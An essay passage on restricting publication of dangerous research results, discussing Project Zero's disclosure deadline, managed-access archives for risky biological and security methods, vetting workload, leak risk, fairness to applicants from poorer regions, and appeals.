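A disclosure deadline has to be enforced even when it is inconvenient. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, gives the maker 90 days to release a repair before the team publishes the flaw. In January 2015 it published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the repair, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Users gained nothing from learning of the flaw two days sooner. The following month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for repairs that are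 nearly ready.

Lifting the restriction after 90 days seems about right for a software flaw. It would be reckless for instructions for making a biological virus, because a fix is not expected within 90 days, or perhaps ever, and the danger can grow as laboratory skills spread. For a result like that, setting a date to review the restriction makes more sense than setting a date to lift it.

### Should archives keep a locked cupboard?

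Smith and Sandbrink want archives and repositories to offer managed access to the riskiest methods and data. They think openness in most research helps against biological threats, so their proposal covers only a small part of research. Scientists increasingly put code, data and protocols in separate repositories, and each can have its own rules. Under their proposal, the paper stays open, and a specialist who needs the risky part applies for access. Repositories for medical data already work this way.

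Others have reached similar conclusions. Sharma and colleagues, who screened bioRxiv for worrying biology research, suggest publishing summaries openly and controlling access to high-risk methods. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes matching access to each tool's risk. *Science* published a similar plan for biological data in 2026, and Yassif, a biosecurity expert, describes growing support for the idea among scientists.

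The student would post the router paper's finding on arXiv as usual and put the attack code in the archive's locked section, where security teams could apply for access. At present she would have to vet them herself, as Grover's lead author did. IBBIS already vets requests for Microsoft's protein designs, but most authors have no organisation to do this for them.

Judging applications for access might be a modest workload for an archive. If authors restricted access to part of 100 papers a year and each paper attracted 20 applications, the archive would have 2,000 to judge. At an hour each, that is roughly one full-time job. These numbers are invented, and a popular result could attract far more applications.

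Not everyone agrees that the risk justifies restricted release. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) reports that many researchers see biological AI tools as a net gain for defence, since the same tools help design antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments. The hardest step is turning a digital design into a protein that works. This is a good argument for leaving most tools open, but a weaker one for publishing a tested laboratory protocol, because the protocol helps with that step.

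Approving more users makes a locked section more useful, but also more likely to leak. Suppose each approved user has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the material in a given year. With 50 users, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%. With 2,221, the number Paltoo and colleagues counted across dbGaP, it would be 89%. One leaked virus protocol could be enough for an attacker, so dbGaP's success with thousands of users doesn't show that the model would work for weapons. Restricted access would suit material that only a few dozen people need.

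Limiting access to a small number of people would exclude researchers in poorer countries and people outside institutions first. A committee in Boston or Geneva will recognise the name of a famous university but may never have heard of a good laboratory in Kisumu. This is unfair, and the mouse studies suggest it would also hold back science, because newcomers were the ones who took research in new directions.

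A restricted archive could appoint reviewers from several regions and publish its approval rates by country, so that people could spot bias. It could let applicants run their analysis on the archive's computers without taking a copy of the material away, which makes it less risky to approve a stranger. Local organisations could vouch for people they know, much as arXiv's endorsers do. None of this fully solves the problem of applicants with no institution, because reviewers may be unable to tell a gifted amateur from a careful criminal on paper.

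Restrictions could also drag on, as the NIH's did. An archive could make them expire unless someone gives a reason to renew them. That rule suits software flaws, but for pathogens the archive could instead require a new decision every two years and publish the reasons as far as possible. The reviewers might renew every restriction, though there would at least be a list of the renewals.

Somebody also has to hear appeals, most obviously from refused applicants. An archive could copy the appeal panel from the NSA's 1981 review scheme, with a deadline for each decision.

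But the people with the most at stake may never apply. The café owner with a second-hand router doesn't know that a restricted file about it exists, so she can't appeal against the restriction. Somebody would have to appeal for her, perhaps a consumer group or a national security centre with the right to ask why a file is still closed. None of the proposals above gives anyone that job.
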